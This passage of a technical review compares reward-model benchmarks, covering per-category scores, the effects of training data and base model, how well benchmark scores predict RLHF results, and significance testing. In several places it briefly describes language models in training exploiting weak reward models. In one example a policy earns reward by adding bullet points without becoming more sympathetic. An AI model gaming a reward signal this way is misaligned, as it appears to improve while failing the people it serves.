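| 95% | 85% | 86% | 88% | 95% |
| 97% | 91% | 91% | 93% | 97% |

A random scorer should average about 21 on RewardBench 2, with 25 in five categories and close to zero in Ties. Malik and colleagues trained a few deliberately bad reward models on reversed labels, and one of them scored 54.2 on RewardBench and 22.1 on RewardBench 2.

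The guessing rate is lower for judges that see only two answers at a time. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-answer item into three separate comparisons and counts the item as correct only if the judge wins all of them. A judge that flips a coin each time would get 12.5%, so comparing low scores obtained this way with a classifier's scores makes the judge look worse than it is.

These figures help separate the effect of the stricter format from the effect of harder material. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1 on RewardBench and averages 74.5 on the five four-answer categories of RewardBench 2, a drop of 20.6 points. If the new comparisons were as easy for the model as the old ones, it would score at least 85, and about 88 if its scores were normally distributed. The format therefore explains at most 10 points of the drop, more likely about 7, and harder material explains the rest.

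RewardBench 2's material is not harder than RewardBench's in every category. INF-ORM scored 93.6 on Safety in RewardBench and 96.4 in RewardBench 2, although it now had to beat three wrong answers instead of one. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 rose from 93.0 to 96.9 on Safety. It also scored 91.7 on Focus, compared with 89.9 on Chat Hard, the older category that Focus resembles. For these models, the individual comparisons in Safety and Focus must be easier than their counterparts in RewardBench.

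The overall drop varied widely between models. According to Liu and colleagues, InternLM2-20B-Reward fell from 90.2 to 56.3, while the main 8-billion-parameter model in Skywork's second series fell only from 96.4 to 84.1. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for their own models than for other developers' models, and they suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

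### The first results by category

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, including Skywork's second series, which came out a month after the benchmark.

| Category | Lowest of the 21 | Highest of the 21 | Models above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 67.4 | 87.2 | 0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 35.0 | 66.3 | 0 |
| Math | 61.7 | 89.8 | 0 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 96.9 | 17 |
| Focus | 80.5 | 98.4 | 17 |
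| Ties | 67.2 | 90.6 | 2 |

These models' scores span fewer than nine points on Safety, compared with 31 on Precise Instruction Following. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, ranked second overall, scored 54.4 on Precise Instruction Following, and most of the others scored below 50.

One reason may be that following an instruction exactly has little to do with how good an answer looks. Learning to recognise helpful, accurate writing doesn't help a reward model when all four answers come from the same model and differ in whether every sentence ends with an emoji. A classifier also has to score an answer in one pass, without going through it sentence by sentence.

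### An order of difficulty that depends on the judge

Three of the four models that scored below 90 on Focus are among the strongest general-purpose language models in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest Focus score and the highest Math score.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.5 | 84.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 61.9 | 66.3 |
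| Math | 89.8 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 88.1 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 80.5 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 81.1 | 81.2 |

Math was the easiest category for Gemini but the fifth easiest for the Skywork classifier, which got about 22 fewer of the 183 items right. Focus was Skywork's easiest category and the fourth easiest for Gemini, which got about 89 fewer of the 495 items right.

Gemini's lead in Math is easy to understand, since it can work through a problem before judging the solutions. Its Focus score is more surprising, because a model that solves college mathematics can surely tell an essay about the reasons for the atomic bomb from one about its environmental effects. Gemini may have given credit to polished answers that were slightly off topic. The prompt format may also have affected its score. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on general-purpose models, one asking for the best of the four answers and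 the other for a rating of each from 1 to 10. With ratings, judges often gave several answers the same number and received only partial credit for the item.

The Skywork classifier had an advantage in Focus because of its training data. The older Skywork preference data, the starting point for the second series, contains thousands of pairs in which a well-formed answer is wrong in some specific way. Training experiments by Malik and colleagues show how much such data can matter.

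### Which data helped, and why the base model mattered in Math

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model (the language model they turned into a reward model), the preference data and the training settings. The two data sets were the Tulu mixture, about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labelled, and Skywork's 80,000 pairs from 2024. The table shows some of the results. Each row is the best of several training runs, so small differences mean little.

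| Base model and data | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu | 69.1 | 31.9 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
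| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Skywork | 60.6 | 31.9 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, both | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, both | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

On all five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the models trained on Skywork's data scored 7 to 22 points higher in Focus and 5 to 9 points higher in Safety than those trained on the Tulu data, but 8 to 13 points lower in Factuality. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these differences nearly cancel, so the two models' means differ by only 1.1 points despite their quite different strengths. Training on both data sets gave the highest mean on every base model.

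Neither data set had a consistent effect on Math, where the base model mattered more. Trained on both data sets, the Qwen model scored 71.6, about ten points more than the Llama model of similar size and slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen's models are strong at mathematics, and reward models built on them seem to inherit that. The gap also appeared in reward models built on versions of Qwen and the smaller Llama that had not yet been trained to chat, which scored 68.3 and 61.2. Preference pairs label one solution as better than another, which is a poor way to teach a model the algebra needed to see why.

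The Qwen model trained only on the Tulu data looks like an exception, but its score of 64.5 is the result of a second pass through the training data.

| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu data | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 73.3 | 38.1 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 63.2 | 47.5 | 63.4 |
| Two passes | 69.1 | 31.9 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 |

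(The published table of these runs has its column headings in the wrong order, as the paper's other results show. I use the corrected order here.) After one training pass, the model had most of the usual Qwen advantage in Math. A second pass raised the mean score by 0.3 points, which put this version into the main results, but it lowered scores in four of the six categories, including Safety by almost ten points. Developers usually make only one pass to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass often helped, and eight of their 18 best models were trained for two passes, but a third brought no strong benefit.

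Skywork's second series provides a separate check on the role of the base model, because Liu and colleagues trained all of its main models on the same 26 million pairs. The smallest, built on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 71.6 in Math, 12 points more than the one built on Llama 3.2 1B, but scored lower in each of the other five categories. At 8 billion parameters, the Math scores were nearly equal, at 77.0 for Qwen and 77.6 for Llama.

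Increasing the base model from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the scores of the Llama models trained on both data sets by 7 to 12 points in Factuality, Math and Ties, but slightly lowered their scores in Safety, Focus and Precise Instruction Following. Safety and Focus had little room to rise, but Precise Instruction Following was more than 50 points below the maximum.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a similar contrast over a wider range of sizes. Nikulkov trained reward models on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using Skywork's cleaned data from 2024 and the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The smallest was near or below the guessing rate in most categories. The largest scored 93.1 on Safety and 91.1 on Focus, but only 38.1 on Precise Instruction Following, where it beat the smallest by ten points. With this data, a developer could bring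 Safety and Focus close to the ceiling just by choosing a larger base model, but would make little progress on Precise Instruction Following, which has the most room for improvement.

### Telling the judge the rules

A general-purpose judge can improve a great deal without training. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) gave a language model 100 labelled examples from each category, had it write about a page of guidance, and added that guidance to the judge's prompt. It then tested the judge on the remaining items, excluding Ties. The simpler of its two methods writes the guidance with little searching, while the full method tries several versions and keeps the best.

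| Judge | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no guidance | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simple guidance | 80.7 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 95.4 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full method | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no guidance | 52.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 64.3 | 42.8 | 71.5 | 93.3 | 80.5 |

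Without guidance, Safety was the second-hardest category for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the simple version of the guidance raised its score above 95. The judge could probably already recognise the refusals but had not been told that the benchmark counts them as correct. Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, improved by a similar amount. Low Safety scores for such judges therefore reflect a mismatch with the benchmark's policy on refusals more than an inability to read the answers well.

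Precise Instruction Following was different. Both judges improved, but DeepSeek gained 31 points and Qwen3-8B only 13. Knowing that the constraint decides the matter helps a judge only if it can also check the constraint. (The 76.1 rests on just 60 items, because the other 100 went into writing the guidance.)

Giving the judge tools is another way to improve the checking. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a tool-using judge with only 4 billion parameters that scored 55.0 on Precise Instruction Following. The next-best model in the comparison scored 41.9, though the comparison leaves out the strongest Skywork classifiers.

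### The ceiling in late 2026

No model leads in every category. The next table compares the guided DeepSeek judge with three earlier leaders: Skywork's experimental 40M version, LMUnit (a judge from Contextual AI that scores answers against written criteria) and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Category | Skywork-V2 8B-40M | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
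| Factuality | 87.9 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 84.4 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 67.8 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 76.1 |
| Math | 83.1 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 84.7 |
| Safety | 97.3 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 99.2 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 92.3 |
| Ties | 83.9 | 90.1 | 81.1 | not tested |

The 40M model scores 86.5 overall, the highest of any single reward model here. It got about four Focus items and twelve Safety items wrong, and correcting all of them would raise its overall score by only 0.6 points. A perfect score on Precise Instruction Following would add 5.4 points, compared with about 2.7 each for Math and Ties and 2.0 for Factuality.

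Precise Instruction Following separates the four leaders most clearly, with 22 points between the best and the worst. Focus has a spread of 19 points, but only because of Gemini's low score; the other three are within seven points of one another. In Math, the spread is 17 points. In Factuality, the top three are within four points of one another but at least 12 points short of a perfect score. Safety and Focus no longer distinguish well between the best specialised classifiers, though they still separate those classifiers from general-purpose judges given no guidance.

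The remaining headroom may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and far stronger general models have appeared since. A current model that works through each problem would very likely score above 89.8 in Math, where questions range from school geometry to college calculus.

There is a different reason to be cautious about the Skywork scores. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for wrong labels. (Land also co-created RewardBench 2.) They compared the answers of 114 models and flagged items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with the official label. A reward model that judges well should often disagree with such labels. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other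 reward models.

That is hard to explain by good judgement alone. Land and Bikel suggest that the training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that Skywork tuned the model to them too closely, but they cannot tell which from their data. The finding covers several preference benchmarks together, so it does not show how many points the model gained this way on RewardBench 2. The question matters most for Focus, because nobody checked that category's labels one by one. A score of 99.2 there could mean that nearly all the labels are right, or that the model has also learned some of the wrong ones.

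The benchmark as a whole is not saturated, and a Stanford database of benchmark results with 188 tested models also lists it as unsaturated. New reward models still score far below the leaders. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two 8-billion-parameter models that scored 65.6 and 65.7, slightly below ArmoRM, a model from 2024.

Safety can still reveal damage even though the leaders are near its ceiling, as Chat could on RewardBench. *VERA* (2026) repeatedly updated two judges on new material, after which the smaller one, based on Qwen3-8B, scored only 49.6 on a held-out part of Safety. It failed mainly on items where the right answer was a refusal. Its agreement with human preferences on a set of general conversations, 66.4%, did not reveal the problem. A short round of training on 900 selected comparisons brought Safety back to 86.9 but lowered that agreement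 to 65.2%. A developer who had stopped reporting Safety because the best models score 97 would have seen only the small drop in agreement and might have rejected the repair.

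## Whether benchmark gains carry over to trained models

A benchmark tests a reward model on fixed answers. In training, the reward model scores whatever the language model writes, and the language model changes in response, so it can start making mistakes that no test pair contains. Checking whether a better benchmark score leads to a better language model requires training language models, which is expensive. The few groups that have done it disagree about how well benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained model.

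### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checked it against trained language models. One part of PPE has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, labelled by the votes of 6,120 people. The other part tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one language model. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right.

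The training experiment used nine popular, high-scoring reward models, each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. Each copy was then trained on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models blind, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

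The table adds RewardBench scores for six of the reward models. The agreement figures show how often each reward model matched human voters' preferences, and come from the group's shorter account, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

| Reward model used in training | RewardBench | Agreement with voters | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | – | 64.6 | 1209 |
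| InternLM2-7B-Reward | – | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 60.6 | 1189 |
| none (the original Llama) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 59.3 | 1172 |

Training with the three reward models that scored highest on RewardBench did not improve the language model. Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and results after training, and it is −0.73 for the six reward models with scores in the table. The differences in outcome are modest. On the usual Arena scale, the 44-point gap between first and last place means that the first-place model wins about 56% of comparisons with the last. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points,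 so the last four models can't be reliably ranked.

Agreement with individual votes was the best predictor. Prediction improved further when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's scores in its weaker categories instead of its average, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. If so, raising a reward model's score in its best category would do little to improve the trained model. But they compared dozens of measures against only nine outcomes, so some would have correlated well by chance. Several of the researchers had also helped to make the Athene models, which came first and second.

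### Accuracy as a predictor, by category

To avoid paying for human votes, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model as the true judge. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the judge and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench and how much of the possible improvement a language model achieved with it.

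Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and at 0.64 with those of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method in which the language model repeatedly writes answers and shifts towards those that score well. Copies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

Wen and colleagues also split the prompts by RewardBench category. The table gives rank correlations between accuracy in one category and results on Chat prompts or on prompts from the same category.

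| Accuracy measured on | Best-of-N, Chat | Best-of-N, same category | PPO, Chat | PPO, same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Safety | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Math | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Even for Chat prompts, accuracy on Chat Hard predicted results better than accuracy on Chat did. The ceiling effect is a likely reason, because all ten reward models get nearly every Chat pair right, so their scores vary too little to predict much. Math accuracy predicted best-of-N results in mathematics fairly well but barely predicted PPO results. Wen and colleagues suspect that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training. The uncertainties are between 0.04 and 0.11, so small differences in the table may be noise.

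They also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting answers by score then yields real improvement equal to a fixed share of the apparent improvement. They computed the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form. For pairwise accuracy $a$, the share is

$$\sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

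This is 50% at an accuracy of 75%, 90% at 90%, 98% at 95% and 99.9% at 99%. Under this assumption, the last few points of accuracy add very little. The experiments did not always follow the curve. With some judges, true quality fell as selection became stronger. Independent noise can't cause this, but a consistent preference for length or formatting could, because stronger selection picks more answers that benefit from it.

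### Why equally accurate reward models teach differently

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores (low variance) to the answers a language model is likely to write.

Suppose a language model gives a poor, a fair and a good answer with equal probability, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, one step changes the logarithm of each answer's relative weight by

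$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. The average quality starts at 0.500.

| Reward model | Poor | Fair | Good | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Quality after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.501 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3 of 3 | 0.107 | 0.544 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.162 | 0.547 |

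Reward models A and B are equally accurate, but the language model improves about 40 times as much with B. Multiplying A's scores by 40 would give them the same spread as B's, and developers usually do put scores on a common scale. This rescaling does not help if A's scores are already widely spread elsewhere, such as between gibberish and sensible text. On a benchmark of such pairs, A would get a perfect score, even though a competent language model almost never writes gibberish.

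Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. They also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the true judge. One of their reward models ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but with compressed scores. The language model improved more slowly with it than with reward models that misranked about 35 to 40% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. After one pass through the data, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the comparison included the artificial reward model with compressed scores.

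With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could eventually do harm, so speed is not the only thing that matters. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, only the top-ranked answer matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

Reward model C gets a pair wrong and still does slightly better than B. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. During reinforcement learning, a language model can get stuck on mediocre answers that it already writes often, so scoring them too low can push it towards better ones. Errors on answers that the language model hardly ever writes make almost no difference. Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to weight errors by the harm they do. The adjusted measure usually correlated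 better with results after training, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Thirty-one reward models on newer benchmarks

An easier check is whether RewardBench gains show up on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 leading open reward models. Scores on RewardBench and the newer benchmarks rose together overall, but as RewardBench scores went from about 80 to above 90, scores elsewhere sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. Most of the top 20 models were closely related, so many of these gains came from variations on one recipe. For example, a variant of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model with a different loss function scored 0.7 points higher than the original on RewardBench, but 0.2 points lower on average across seven benchmarks.

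Their main results include eight older open reward models with RewardBench scores from 89.0 to 95.1. These scores have a correlation of 0.91 with scores on PPE's human-preference part and 0.84 with scores on RewardBench 2, but only 0.24 with scores on PPE's correctness part and 0.07 with scores on RM-Bench, which penalizes a preference for style. Gains near the top of RewardBench seem to have carried over much more to tests of what people prefer than to tests of correctness. However, eight related models are a small sample. Also, of the six reward models in Frick and colleagues' experiment that have RewardBench scores, the one with the highest score agreed with voters least.

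### A correlation of 0.87, and a plateau

Malik and colleagues got a more favourable result with RewardBench 2. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early stage of Ai2's Tulu 3 model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results in this best-of-N sampling.

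Factuality had the highest correlation, and Math was especially informative about mathematics and coding tasks. Focus and Ties had lower correlations, and Malik and colleagues note that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills in these two categories. They also tried having stronger language models write the 16 answers, but so many answers were then correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a writer weak enough to avoid this ceiling effect.

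A high correlation over 113 models is compatible with a low one among the leaders. If a group of models has only a fraction $u$ of the full spread in benchmark scores (measured by the standard deviation), and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation of $r$ shrinks to

$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If benchmark scores had a quarter of the spread, a correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.40. A one-point difference in score would still predict as much as before, but the differences between models would be small compared with the scatter. This effect, called range restriction, can't turn a positive relationship negative by itself. In a sample of nine models, though, a true correlation of 0.40 would come out negative about one time in seven.

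Frick and colleagues chose nine high-scoring reward models, so range restriction probably explains part of their result. Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments suggest two further explanations. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 on average before this training, and the version that Ai2 had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
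|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts, good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, matching prompts, poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their levels are not comparable.)

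One explanation is that the result after PPO stops improving once the reward model is good enough. Over the twelve reward models in the first two rows, RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.88 with that result, but over the nine good ones the correlation is −0.26. Range restriction alone would lower it only to about 0.50. Among the good models, one that scored 49.8 produced a language model just as good as one that scored 68.5. For best-of-N sampling, the correlation over the same nine models is still 0.71, although it drops to 0.35 without the lowest scorer.

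The other explanation is that the reward models differ in lineage as well as accuracy. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-N sampling, yet they barely improved the Tulu language model in PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model but were trained differently after that. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should share the language model's lineage, and they advise developers to copy a leading model's recipe instead of using the model itself. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO result across the other fourteen is −0.72, because the highest scorers don't share the language model's lineage.

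Lineage explains Frick and colleagues' results less well. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did not improve the language model it was used to train, though both belong to the same family, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from another family, did. Frick and colleagues trained with DPO, which might depend less on lineage. The Skywork model might also have overfitted to RewardBench.

RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench and leaves more headroom, but it still predicts PPO results poorly. It ranks the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment in much the same order as RewardBench does. Scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.97 across these models, and about 0.90 without the three poor models. The other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues checked also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

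### Newer tests

Developers still use RewardBench mainly to rule out bad reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes choosing a reward model for a large training project this way. Reward models with low scores usually led to poor language models, but the one with the highest score did not necessarily lead to the best language model.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) compares two generative judges that had nearly equal benchmark scores but opposite results in training. On a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 and RRM-32B scored 88.5, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

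Lai and colleagues then examined the judges' explanations. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained with that judge can earn reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B for 20.1%. They report that a higher share of unsound reasons is associated with worse results after training. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them, which affects the exact percentages but not the collapse.

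*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. That may be because its outcome tests are also about personal preferences. Wen and colleagues had already found that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better when the test prompts resemble the later task.

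### Following one gain in a hard category

Malik and colleagues' runs make it possible to trace a large category gain through to a trained language model. The three reward models below share the Tulu base and had one pass through their data. (The category scores in the last row come from the best run with that data, which may be a slightly different one from the run used in PPO.)

| Training data | Factuality | Safety | Focus | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
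|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 70.3 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Skywork | 62.9 | 91.1 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Both | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Replacing the Tulu data with Skywork's raised the score on Focus, the successor to Chat Hard, by almost 23 points and the overall score by nearly 6. But results got worse in both PPO and best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues attribute the loss in PPO to Skywork's training prompts, which differ from those used in PPO. That does not explain the worse best-of-N results, because best-of-N sampling involves no further training. The 7-point drop in Factuality is a more likely cause there, since Factuality scores best predict best-of-N results.

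Training on both data sets kept most of the gain in Safety and Focus and restored Factuality. Best-of-N and PPO results recovered to about the level reached with the Tulu data alone, or slightly above it. The 29-point gain in Focus made almost no visible difference to these tasks. It might matter more to users who want answers that stay on topic, but checking that would take a different test.

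## Measuring gains when categories differ in difficulty

The three training mixtures just compared differed by as much as 29 points on Focus, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. Most published gains are much smaller, and whether chance could explain one depends on how many items the category has and how many of them the model already gets right. How large a gain looks also depends on the scale used to report it. Results below without a cited source are new calculations from published scores.

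### Sampling error

The items in a category are a sample of the prompts that its developers could have used, and a model would score a little differently on another sample. For a score $p$ on $n$ items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score lies within two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

| Category | Model | Score | Items | Standard error | Items in five points |
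|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | ArmoRM | 96.9 | 358 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Chat Hard | ArmoRM | 76.8 | 456 | 2.0 | 23 |
| Focus | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 495 | 0.6 | 25 |
| Precise Instruction Following | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 160 | 3.7 | 8 |

Precise Instruction Following has the most headroom of the four categories but the least precise scores, so a large gain is possible but a small one is hard to detect. A five-point gain there is eight items. Skywork's 40M version beat the main version by 1.5 points in this category, which is two or three items. The guided DeepSeek judge's score of 76.1 comes from only 60 items and has a standard error of 5.5. Chat scores are precise but have little room to rise.

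### Counting the pairs that changed

Standard errors like these treat two models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they answer the same items, and a comparison can use that. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores every item that both models get right or both get wrong. It counts the items that the new model fixes, $b$, and those that it breaks, $c$. If neither model is better, each changed item is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

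$$2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ. By convention, a result passes if this is below 5%.

ArmoRM made 11 errors on Chat. A new model that gets right every pair ArmoRM got right has to fix six of those errors for its gain to be significant at the 5% level, because a five-to-zero split in either direction happens by chance 6.25% of the time. If the new model gets one pair wrong that ArmoRM got right, it has to fix eight errors, and if it gets two such pairs wrong, it has to fix ten. If it gets three wrong, even fixing all 11 is not enough.

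Several results from earlier sections fail this test. The Bradley-Terry loss led focal loss by five pairs on Chat, which is too small a lead to pass regardless of how the two models did on individual pairs. CHARM's gains of two or three pairs on Chat Hard are also too small to pass.

Published scores often don't show whether a larger gain could be due to chance. RevisEval improved GPT-4o's Chat Hard score by a net 20 pairs. If it corrected 20 verdicts and introduced no new errors, the gain is almost certainly not due to chance. If it corrected 60 and introduced 40 new errors, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 5.7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Distinguishing these cases requires the verdicts on individual pairs, but most papers report only averages.

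Easy items that both models solve have no effect on the test, although they do shrink the gain in points. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested judges of computer-using agents on 1,019 recorded runs and reported 284 hard ones separately. The best judge scored below 70% on the hard runs and the average judge 52%. A ten-point gain on these runs would appear as 2.8 points on the full set. If nothing else changed, McNemar's test would give the same result for both, so a separate score for hard items makes a gain easier to see but no more certain. (Most of the hard runs are ones on which the annotators had disagreed, so their labels may also be less reliable, though two senior reviewers settled each case.)

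A developer who tests six categories at the 5% level has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the categories behave independently. Dividing the 5% by six keeps that chance to at most 5%, but then a new model has to fix eight of ArmoRM's 11 Chat errors and add no new ones for its gain to be statistically significant. The test also compares only two finished models. Supporting a claim about a training method requires several training runs, because a second run with the same data would produce a slightly different reward model.

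It helps to calculate in advance the smallest gain that can be detected in each category. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 47 planning tasks for AI agents and treated smaller effects as unresolved, not as absent. In a paired comparison on $n$ items, if a share $d$ of the verdicts change, the smallest gain that a study would detect 80% of the time is roughly $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$. If 15% of the verdicts on Precise Instruction Following change, this gain is 8.6 points, or about 14 items.

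### Points, errors removed and log-odds

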